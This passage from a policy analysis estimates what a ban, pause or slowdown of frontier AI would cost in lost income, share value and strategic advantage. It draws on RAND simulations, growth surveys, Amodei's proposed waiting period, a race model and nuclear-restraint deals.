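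Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. They also surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers and people with a record of accurate forecasting. In one question, they asked respondents to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks, and that autonomous researchers could compress years of work into months or days. This scenario is close to Sytsma's Agent World.

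Under that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent in both periods without it. The company employees and policy researchers, whom the survey groups together as AI experts, expected 3.7 and then 5.3 percent under rapid progress, compared with 2.5 and then 3.0 percent otherwise.

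The table converts these figures into Sytsma's units, using Sytsma's discount rate of 8 percent. The calculation adds each amount of extra growth to a 2 percent growth rate for twenty years.

| Estimate | Extra growth (points a year) | Multiple of 2025 output | Applied to the US ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| IMF | 0.1–0.8 | 0.1–0.8 | 3–25 |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | 0.4–1.4 | 12–42 |
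| Economists, if progress is rapid | 0.8–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 | 25–32 |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 1.2–2.3 | 1.3–2.6 | 39–79 |
| Sytsma's median, with steady growth | 2.6 | 3.0 | 91 |

The first three rows estimate the effect of AI as a whole, much of which would come from tools that an agreement could leave legal, so they are not lower estimates of the cost of the same ban. The survey's rapid scenario is the closest match to Agent World, and economists' forecasts for it imply a loss of about one year's output, not far below Sytsma's low estimate of 1.2. Even if autonomous AI added only 0.1 points a year, a lasting ban would cost the United States about $3 trillion. It is therefore hard to dispute that a ban of this kind would mean trillions of dollars in lost income.

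The best-known low estimate came from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who projected in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years (AI Frontiers, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). He reasoned that most of the tasks AI could affect were either of little value or beyond what it could do reliably. His estimate is now out of date because he was judging the systems of the time, and AI can now do many more tasks without help.

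Others expect far more. The White House review *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* lists estimates from about 1 to 45 percent of output. A paper for the Bank for International Settlements gives the highest, projecting that AI will raise US output by 20 to 45 percent within ten years, or about 1.8 to 3.8 points of extra growth a year. Yet its model lets AI replace people only in part. If this projection is right, permitted AI could deliver gains that Sytsma attributes to agents, and banning full autonomy would cost much less. The review also cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that growth would reach 45 percent a year if machines could do everything people do.

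According to the White House review, investment in AI added 1.3 percent to US output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence of how much AI will eventually raise productivity, and it does not rule out the lowest estimates, because building a data centre counts towards output whether or not anyone later makes good use of it.

Better AI may not settle the disagreement either. Karger and colleagues found that experts differ more over what highly capable AI would do to the economy than over how soon it will arrive. In a survey that closed in February 2026, economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of only 14 percent, and some may have raised their estimates since then because of the year's progress. But an economist who expects slow adoption and other bottlenecks to hold back growth could accept that AI had become far more capable and still forecast growth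 of 3.5 percent.

### Agents already at work

Tool World was a possible future when Sytsma's study appeared in October 2025, though agents were already emerging. Companies now use AI agents for programming and other office work, so an economy with no agents is no longer the natural alternative to Agent World. A new agreement could still prevent the development of better agents.

Less income is at stake if countries can keep the AI agents they already have, as they could under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. If those agents could deliver a quarter of the extra growth in Sytsma's median case once companies had learned to use them well, the loss from banning better ones would fall from 3.0 to about 2.3 times 2025 output.

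How much income existing agents can generate depends partly on the rules for hardware. In Sytsma's model, much of Agent World's growth comes from running more agents, not only from making each one more capable. If an agreement froze AI's abilities but let companies build more data centres, they could keep adding copies of today's agents. This would preserve a good part of the gain if those agents could replace workers with little supervision, and much less if a person had to check each new copy's work. Limiting total hardware would cost more because it would also restrict the number of copies.

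An agreement that forced companies to switch off existing agents would also be more expensive because companies know what those agents earn or save them, and could claim compensation for a loss they can document. The gains from systems nobody has built are much harder to prove, and a government might settle for less than their expected value.

The US economy does not yet show a surge from agents. It grew at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026). *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach 2026) reports that the IMF expects US growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027. These rates are close to the 2.1 percent annual potential growth that CBO (2026) projects through 2030, and not far above Tool World's 2.0 percent.

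This is only weak evidence against Sytsma's estimate, since the two simulated economies also stay close for the first decade or so. In a later paper, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), Sytsma notes that electricity and the internet took time to have their full effect. The White House review likewise traces many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to investments in the 1970s and 1980s. A long delay in AI's effects would make a ban cheaper, because it would push the lost income further into the future.

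Output is also an incomplete measure of what a government would give up. The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect that, if AI progresses rapidly, the share of American adults who work or want work will fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. A government worried about unemployment, or about income shifting from workers to the owners of AI, might count avoiding these as a benefit of a ban and accept a smaller payment.

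### The same estimate for China and the world

Applying Sytsma's multiples to other economies gives a rough idea of the scale. The figures below are in trillions of dollars and are based on 2025 output. Using 2026 estimates would raise them by about 6 to 11 percent.

| | Output in 2025 | Income forgone through 2045 | Including later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.8 | 37–86 | 74–237 |
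| China | 19.5 | 23–55 | 47–150 |
| World | 118.4 | 142–331 | 284–911 |

The figures for China are less reliable than those for the United States, because Sytsma designed the model for advanced economies. China's economy is growing faster than the one in Tool World. If it grew by 4 percent a year for two decades without agents, the present value of its output over that time would be about 14 times 2025 output instead of 12, and giving up a 10 percent boost would cost correspondingly more. But Chinese wages are lower than American ones, so an agent that replaced a Chinese worker would save less money.

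The world total is probably too high. It assumes that Ethiopia would lose the same share of its output as the United States, although agents need expensive hardware and many Ethiopian workers earn very little. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China already account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. If that pattern lasted, the two countries' share of the lost income would be much larger than their combined 42 percent share of world output.

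## The cost of a pause or a slower pace

A delay costs a country less than a ban because the better AI still arrives eventually. In the simplified median case, autonomous agents raise US growth from 2.0 to 4.6 percent a year, and a permanent ban costs about three times 2025 output over twenty years. If the faster growth instead starts a year late, output is 2.5 percent lower in every later year. The loss comes to 0.36 times 2025 output, or about $11 trillion, which is about an eighth of the cost of the ban.

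The cost of a delay is roughly proportional to the extra growth it postpones, so it varies as widely as the growth forecasts do. In the mildest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and losing a year of that extra growth would leave output less than 0.5 percent lower. In the most extreme scenario, output grows by 15 percent a year, and losing a year of the extra growth would leave output about 11 percent lower.

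### RAND's value for a year

Sytsma estimates how much a country would gain by reaching takeoff a year sooner. Takeoff is the point at which agents can start helping to make more agents. The calculation gives each simulated economy, in every year from just before takeoff, the output that it would otherwise have had a year later. If *Y*(*z*) is output in year *z* and *r* is the discount rate,

value of a year = sum of [*Y*(*z* + 1) − *Y*(*z*)] / (1 + *r*)^(*z* − 2025)

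The sum runs to 2044. The results below are percentages of 2025 output.

| Discount rate (percent) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 70 | 590 |
| 8 | 20 | 60 | 380 |
| 12 | 20 | 40 | 230 |

At a discount rate of 8 percent, the median is 60 percent of a year's output. Sytsma assumes that the value builds up evenly, which makes each month worth 5 percent, or about $1.4 trillion for the United States. (With actual 2025 output it would be about $1.5 trillion.)

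The value of speeding up can differ from the cost of slowing down, so this figure should not be read as the price of a month's delay. The two differ mainly because the calculation brings forward all growth, including the part that comes from a larger population and human research. It would still give about 20 percent for an economy that grew by 2.0 percent a year without any agents, and 60 percent, the same as Sytsma's median, for one that grew by 4.6 percent. A pause on frontier AI would not hold back the ordinary growth, so the better estimate for a year's delay is the 36 percent given above, or a little under $1 trillion a month.

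When growth is explosive, the two values differ even more. Suppose an economy's output would be 100, 110, 140 and 250 in four successive years. Moving everything a year earlier adds 110 to the third year's output, while moving everything a year later subtracts only 30. The 95th percentile, which comes from runs like this, therefore greatly overstates the cost of a delay.

It is also unclear how much an earlier takeoff would affect the economy. The takeoff year is not among the three inputs that best predict how far Agent World pulls ahead, so if agents started multiplying a year sooner, growth might come much less than a year sooner.

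The 2045 cut-off, by contrast, lowers the estimated loss. An economy that has fallen a year behind could stay behind after that date, and if growth of 4.6 percent continued forever, the loss from a year's delay would double to about 76 percent of 2025 output.

Sytsma's further conclusion that safety measures could justify a delay of at most 24 months does not hold up. Sytsma gets this limit by dividing the study's lowest price for giving up agents through 2045, 1.2 times annual output, by 5 percent a month. But the 1.2 is what the most cautious government would need, while the 5 percent comes from the median run and makes no allowance for caution. A country that waits two years still has agents for all the years that follow, so it loses less than a country that never builds them. In the simplified case, a two-year delay costs 0.69 times 2025 output, less than a quarter of the cost of a ban.

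### Amodei's waiting period

The most prominent proposal for a slower pace is in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei rejects a general pause but wants the law to require a wait before a significantly more capable model helps to build its successors. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it.

If takeoff came 60 to 90 days later as a result, it would cost the United States about $3 to $4 trillion at RAND's median estimate of $1.4 trillion a month, or $2 to $3 trillion if only the extra growth counts. Using RAND's 5th and 95th percentile estimates widens the range to between $1 trillion and $26 trillion.

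However, a 60-day wait can delay progress by more or less than 60 days. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait sets them back much less than 60 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the combined effect with a forecasting model of AI development from the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The last column shows the cost of each delay at RAND's $1.4 trillion a month.

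| Measure | What comes later | Delay | Cost ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 months | 2.8 |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 4.9–7.0 |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 5.8 |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 1.3 |
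| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | 1.7 |

AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is the closest match to RAND's agents, so $5 to $7 trillion is a better reading of RAND's figure than $3 to $4 trillion. Counting only the extra growth lowers it to between $3 and $5 trillion. The two analyses give fairly similar results, but they share a model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably cause less delay and cost less.

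Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of the wait. It can still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks, as Parekh explains in *AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. At RAND's rate, that would cost about $0.1 trillion.

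Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a steep fall would have suggested that shareholders expected even a short wait to be expensive.

### A two-year pause and the stock market

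A longer pause would be a much greater shock to shareholders. An investor modelled a pause from the start of 2028 to the end of 2029 to see how it would affect a personal portfolio and how much opposition it would provoke. In the central case, the S&P 500 immediately loses 27.8 percent of its value, or about $20 trillion. The AI revenue forgone through 2040 has a present value of about $112 trillion.

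In this scenario, an international agency restricts data centres above a threshold of roughly the level of the best AI of 2026. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their previous speed. When the pause ends, lasting regulation holds progress to half of what it would have been. The investor assumes that without a pause, economic growth would gradually rise to 30 percent a year by 2040. This assumption is meant as a guess about what financial markets will expect in 2028, when people may have been surprised by how powerful AI has become.

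| Sector | Value before the pause ($ trillion) | Immediate fall (percent) | Fall after a year (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 8 | 56 | 50 |
| Large cloud companies | 22 | 34 | 24 |
| Frontier laboratories | 3 | 69 | 64 |
| Companies selling AI applications | 4 | 44 | 34 |
| Companies outside AI | 35 | 12 | 1 |
| **Total** | **72** | **28** | **18** |

More than a third of the total loss disappears within a year. The investor expects markets to overreact at first, partly because people who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell. Interest rates are about 7 percent in 2029 instead of 11 percent, because AI companies need to borrow less. Lower rates help companies outside AI and would save money for governments with large debts.

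The next table gives the immediate percentage fall in the S&P 500 when the investor changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | 22.5 | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training runs | 22.2 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Growth in available computing power | 24.1 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Strictness of regulation after the pause | 24.5 | 27.8 | 30.3 |
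| Length of the pause (one, two or four years) | 27.5 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Easy improvements still to be made | 27.1 | 27.8 | 28.4 |

Setting the first two assumptions both low or both high gives a range of 18.9 to 35.9 percent.

In the model, the length of the pause hardly affects the loss, because most of the loss comes from slower progress afterwards. Before discounting, less than half a percent of the forgone revenue falls in 2028 and 2029. By 2040, annual AI revenue is $26 trillion with the pause and $201 trillion without it. The latter is 1.7 times world output in 2025. The $112 trillion is therefore mainly the cost of a decade of strict regulation in a world of explosive growth, and is a poor guide to the cost of a two-year pause after which development resumes at full speed.

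The results are also hard to reconcile with one another. The model's output includes an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, although all the companies in the model are together worth only $72 trillion before the pause. The $840 trillion is 7.5 times the present value of thirteen years of lost revenue. Investors apply revenue multiples to a single year's revenue, so applying one to a thirteen-year total counts the same money many times over.

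The $20 trillion figure is more believable, but it depends on the investor's questionable assumption that share prices before the pause are rational and already reflect the expected boom. If markets expected AI revenue to reach $201 trillion a year, AI companies would probably be worth far more than $37 trillion. If markets expect much less, a pause would also take away less.

Commenters on the model objected that it treats the stock market as if it were the economy. Investors who sell AI shares buy something else, and over time companies build other things and workers find other jobs. This is a good reason not to count all the cancelled spending on chips and data centres as a loss, since the money, electricity and engineers would have other uses. It is a weaker reason to leave out the productivity gains that better AI would have brought, because a new factory or apartment block wouldn't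 replace them.

### Shareholders, national income and postponed benefits

A fall in share prices measures how much less profit investors expect. Much of that profit can go to other companies in the same country instead. If a pause keeps a software company from losing its customers to a new AI agent, the AI company's shareholders lose and the software company's shareholders gain. Share prices also leave out what workers and customers would have gained from better AI, so the shareholders' loss can be larger or smaller than the country's.

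National income is the better measure for the price formula because it includes profits, wages and taxes from the whole economy. Adding shareholder losses to it would count profits twice. Lost national income can also differ widely from shareholder losses. The consultancy Capital Economics, for example, expects a retreat in AI investment to slow US growth but probably not cause a recession, as long as demand for AI services holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. Economies that make the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would be more exposed. A pause agreed between the United States and China could therefore impose some of its largest short-term losses on countries that have no frontier laboratory.

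Share prices react much faster than national income. The News International's *AI stocks crash as top lab CEOs demand emergency technology slowdown* (2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply across Asia on 14 September 2026, after the heads of leading laboratories called for a slowdown. No laboratory had yet slowed down, so almost no income had been lost. Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) attributes the past year's gains in share prices mainly to optimism about AI. If some of that optimism was mistaken, the gains it produced might have vanished even without a pause, and a government would have no reason to count them as a cost of restraint.

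Some losses of national income are postponements. If all the benefits of a new technology arrive a year late and nothing else changes, their present value falls by 7.4 percent at a discount rate of 8 percent. A negotiator who claimed the full value of future AI as compensation for a one-year pause would therefore be asking for more than thirteen times the loss.

Some people, though, would die before a postponed benefit reached them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, even a one-year delay would lead to many deaths, which a discount rate does not capture. Drug trials and factories would also take time, so a year's delay in AI might delay cures by less than a year.

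### The price of buying out the owners

The market value of AI companies is a rough check on these estimates, because it is what their owners could get by selling. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*. OpenAI is still private and most recently sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At those prices, buying both companies would cost about $2.75 trillion, roughly 600 times what the ozone fund has committed since 1991.

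Compensating the owners for a pause would cost a government less than that, since the companies could continue to sell their existing models. If the companies' value fell by 69 percent, as the investor's model predicts for frontier laboratories, the owners would lose about $1.9 trillion. A government that bought the companies outright would pay more at first, but would then own their cash, data centres and the income from their current products.

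The amount of compensation would be hard to set. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (2026). It was worth $1.6 trillion by the end of that week, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026), and the next week its shares fell below $83. The bill for this one company could therefore have changed by about half a trillion dollars in less than two weeks. News of the negotiations would move it further, because fear of an uncompensated pause would lower the share price and a promise to pay owners generously would raise it.

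Buying two companies would not secure restraint either, because Google would still be at the frontier and new owners or former employees could start again elsewhere. The laboratories also bear only about a tenth of the shareholder losses in the investor's model. Most of the rest falls on chipmakers and cloud companies, which could argue that their owners deserve compensation too.

At RAND's estimate of $1.4 trillion a month, two months' progress towards takeoff is worth as much to the United States as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Both RAND's estimate and the companies' valuations could be right if AI companies keep only a small share of the value they create and their customers get the rest. But investors may also expect much slower growth than RAND's median run, in which case a delay would cost the country much less than RAND estimates.

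A government can also restrict a company without compensating its shareholders, and often does. Their losses affect the minimum acceptable payment through tax revenue, pensions and political pressure, but the state doesn't have to reimburse them in full.

### What continues during a pause

AI could still become much more useful if developers stopped building new frontier models. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, 2026) lists work that could continue. Developers could adapt existing models to particular tasks with a little extra training, improve the software that lets models use tools, and run data centres more efficiently. Companies could reorganise their work around the AI they already have. Guthmann had not found a good analysis of how much of AI's benefit would remain under a pause.

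The investor's model suggests that much of AI companies' revenue would survive a pause. A pause frees computing power that companies had used for training, so running existing models becomes cheaper and people use them more. AI revenue falls by 2 percent in 2028 but grows by 33 percent in 2029, while the pause is still in force. It reaches $1.2 trillion that year, which is about three and a half times its 2025 level but half what it would have been without the pause.

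The table below applies this to the simplified median case. It shows the present value of the income lost through 2045.

| Restraint | Income lost ($ trillion) |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 91 |
| Two-year stop, with no catching up afterwards | 21 |
| Four years at half speed, with no catching up afterwards | 20 |
| Two-year stop, but existing AI supplies half the extra growth | 11 |
| Two-year stop, with all the lost ground regained in the next two years | 3 |

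A slower pace costs nearly as much as a pause that sets the economy back equally far, but it is more flexible. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that stopping AI progress only to resume it later in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas governments that control the pace can speed up when they are comfortable with the risks and slow down when they are not. That flexibility makes the payer's bill harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance how long the slow periods will last.

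The cost of a pause depends most on whether developers can catch up afterwards. If companies kept buying chips and developing new algorithms during a pause, they could train much better models as soon as it ended, and most of the lost income would return. The investor assumes instead that regulation keeps progress at half speed for years, which is partly why the losses are so high. But if developers catch up fully within two years, the payer has bought only a short delay. A treaty that also limited chips and research would prevent this, but would cost closer to $21 trillion than $3 trillion.

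## The strategic value of being first

A ban or pause would cost a government income even if it had no rivals. A government with rivals also cares who gets better AI first, because the leader may gain power over the others. Nobody buys or sells this advantage, so estimates of its value must come from models of the race or from what states have accepted for giving up other sources of power.

### When a lead feeds on itself

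With most earlier technologies, rivals eventually caught up with the leader. If the same happens with AI, a country that comes second will lose little more than some income for a while. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a worse possibility for the follower, in which the leader's economic advantage reinforces itself and keeps growing. RAND calls this a decisive economic advantage.

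The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI spreads further through the economy. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI and income that pays for more hardware. The follower copies the leader's ideas and builds its own hardware, which tends to close the gaps.

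Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm. Every year the technology gap changes by

change = *h* + *λ* × (technology gap) + *β* × (gap in use)

Here *h* is a temporary head start, and *β* is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. *λ* is negative if copying tends to close the gap and positive if the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement faster than the follower can copy it.

A lead can reinforce itself even when *λ* is negative. Suppose that copying would shrink both the technology gap and the gap in use at a rate of 20 percent a year, and that hardware is plentiful. The lead still grows if *β* times the effect of better technology on use exceeds 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), as it would if both were 0.25.

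Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering twenty years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The table gives the rounded percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's |
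|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 3 months | Slow | 24 | 38 | 39 |
| 12 months | Fast | 21 | 23 | 57 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 24 months | Fast | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20 | 21 | 58 |

The gap between leader and follower closes in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start is. A longer head start mainly makes the other outcomes more extreme. In the runs where the gap widens to less than a hundredfold, the leader ends up on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower.

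The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to become 100 times as rich in twenty years. If the leader then invested a tenth of its income in hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of that investment.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not forecasts. The most important range is the one for *λ*, which is drawn evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. About five in eight runs therefore include self-improving AI by assumption, and these make up 96 percent of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap. Sytsma's counts imply that roughly 78 percent of the runs with self-improving AI reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave this kind of self-improvement a 10 percent chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent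 of the time, compared with an average of 51 percent in Sytsma's runs.

The top of the range is a rough guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the leader's gain stays out of the follower's reach. If only a twentieth stayed out of reach, the top would be about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

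The model measures only the ratio between the two incomes, so it does not put a dollar value on coming second. If the leader's income grew 200-fold while the follower's doubled, the gap would be a hundredfold, but the follower would still be twice as rich as before. Its government would worry less about lost income than about what such a rich rival could do to it. Sytsma doesn't claim that the leader could coerce the follower, since that would also depend on deterrence, institutions and political choices.

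The simulations suggest that a follower would want its compensation early. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich, then obstructs the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. Without self-improving AI, the strongest version of this policy prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one, compared with only 12 percent with self-improving AI. A government that feared self-improving AI could not safely accept second place and wait to see how the leader behaved.

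### The price of second place

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes the race in a form simple enough to yield a price. Two states compete to deploy AI that can do any mental task a person can. Whichever deploys first is the leader and pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. If the system is not safe, both states suffer damage *D*. Their expected payoffs are

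leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of being first:

gap = (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

The damage cancels out because a catastrophe hurts the follower as much as the leader. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack avoids retaliation, so it has more reason to wait when war would be more destructive. In the AI race, a state that waits is no safer, because its rival deploys instead. Greater damage makes the race worse for both states but gives neither a reason to let the other win.

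Tan doesn't calculate a payment for coming second, but it can be calculated from the gap. In this invented example, the prize is worth $20 trillion, the follower gets 10 percent of it, deployment has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the investment costs $1 trillion. The columns show two levels of damage, and all figures are in trillions of dollars.

| | Damage of 50 | Damage of 100 |
|---|---|---|
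| Leader's payoff | 3.4 | −6.6 |
| Follower's payoff | −8.4 | −18.4 |
| **Gap** | **11.8** | **11.8** |
| Each state's payoff if an outside fund gives the follower 11.8 | 3.4 | −6.6 |
| Each state's payoff if the leader gives the follower 5.9 | −2.5 | −12.5 |

An outside fund has to pay the whole $11.8 trillion gap between the leader's and the follower's payoffs, because its money raises only the follower's payoff. If the leader pays instead, each dollar also lowers the leader's payoff, so it closes the gap by two dollars. A transfer of $5.9 trillion is then enough to make the two positions equally attractive.

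When the damage is $100 trillion, the leader expects to lose $6.6 trillion and deploys anyway, because coming second would be worse. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

A state that doubts it can win the race might join an agreement for less than the full $11.8 trillion gap. If it has a 30 percent chance of coming first, it expects to gain only 30 percent of the gap by racing, or about $3.5 trillion. But a payment of that size might not keep it in the agreement if it later could deploy first, because it would then gain the whole gap by doing so.

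The gap shrinks quickly if the follower gets more of the prize. In the example, it falls to $7 trillion when the follower's share is 25 percent and to $2.2 trillion when the share is 40 percent. With an equal split, the leader is $1 trillion worse off than the follower, because only the leader pays for the investment. Tan therefore suggests a treaty that promises the loser part of the winnings, which would serve as a side payment without anyone having to raise the money in advance.

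The weakness of that idea is that the winner has to keep its promise after it has become very hard to force it to. An outside fund would need twice as much money, but it could pay before the race was decided. The follower might reasonably prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one that depends on its rival's goodwill.

The size of the damage cancels out, but the chance of an accident does not, because an unsafe system produces no prize. If the chance of safe deployment were 50 percent instead of 80, the gap in the example would be $7 trillion. Safety research can therefore raise the compensation needed to accept second place. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes that laboratories pay fees to an organisation that helps them cooperate, and that the fees fund safety research. If the research worked, it would make the race less dangerous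 but winning more valuable.

The damage also stops cancelling out when a government trusts its own laboratories more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent. With damage of $50 trillion, the gap rises from $11.8 trillion to $22.2 trillion, mostly because the government now expects to prevent $10 trillion of damage by going first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Both governments may believe they are the safer one, and each would then demand the higher price.

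The prize in Tan's model includes both income and power, so adding the whole gap to the income forgone under a ban would count some income twice. Only the part that comes from outranking a rival belongs in the strategic term of the price formula, and Tan's model does not separate that part from the income. Nobody has a good estimate of *V*, so it is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the price than for setting one.

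### What states accepted for nuclear restraint

States have occasionally accepted money or goods in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons or the means to make them. These deals are the closest thing to a market price for strategic restraint, and the sums were small.

In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised the United States to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme. The freeze covered a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a partly built plant for reprocessing fuel, according to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal. In return, North Korea was to receive two modern power reactors that would be harder to use for making weapons. These were due by 2003, and it would get 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was complete.

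The reactors had a budget of $4.6 billion. The consortium had spent $1.56 billion on them when it cancelled them in 2006, of which South Korea had paid $1.13 billion, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. The United States also provided about $400 million of fuel oil, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014). The eight-year freeze therefore cost about $2 billion, or $250 million a year.

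The deal collapsed after American officials announced in 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret weapons programme. The consortium stopped the oil, and North Korea said it would restart its frozen facilities and then expelled the international inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and declared two years later that it had built nuclear weapons. Another attempt, from 2007 to 2009, cost the United States $146 million in fuel oil and $45 million in help disabling facilities. It ended after North Korea launched a long-range rocket and tested a nuclear device.

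North Korea may have cheated because it valued the weapons more than the reactors, because it doubted that the reactors would ever arrive, or both. The payers had fallen badly behind. The US Congress temporarily cut the money for oil in 1998, and workers poured the first concrete for the main reactor buildings in August 2002, only a year before the original deadline for finishing the reactors. The oil, like the ozone fund's grants, replaced what the banned equipment had supplied, in this case heating and electricity. It did not compensate North Korea for giving up the power that nuclear weapons would bring.

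When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 nuclear warheads, along with missiles and bombers to carry them. In the *Trilateral Statement* (1994), the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia. In the first ten months, Russia would supply 100 tons of low-enriched uranium as fuel for Ukrainian power stations, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million, which it would deduct from what it already owed for Russian uranium.

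Ukraine's compensation covered the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* explains. The United States also helped pay to dismantle the missiles, bombers and silos. According to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, both sides carried out the agreement fairly smoothly.

The price was low partly because Ukraine could not readily use the weapons it was giving up. The launch codes were in Moscow, and keeping the arsenal would have cost more than $1 billion a year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Once Held 1,900 Nuclear Warheads*. The price was also low because Ukraine received promises to respect its territory. Russia broke them by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022, and Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) faults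 the other signatories for doing too little to stop it. If the payment for restraint on AI includes a security guarantee, governments that remember Ukraine will discount it heavily and may ask for more money or stronger protection.

Both cases probably understate what a leading AI power would want. We see prices only for deals that somebody thought worth making, and the states that valued their nuclear weapons most never offered to sell them. The United States and China also have working control of their AI, which Ukraine did not have over its warheads, and they are far richer than North Korea. Two billion dollars is less than 0.01% of annual American output.

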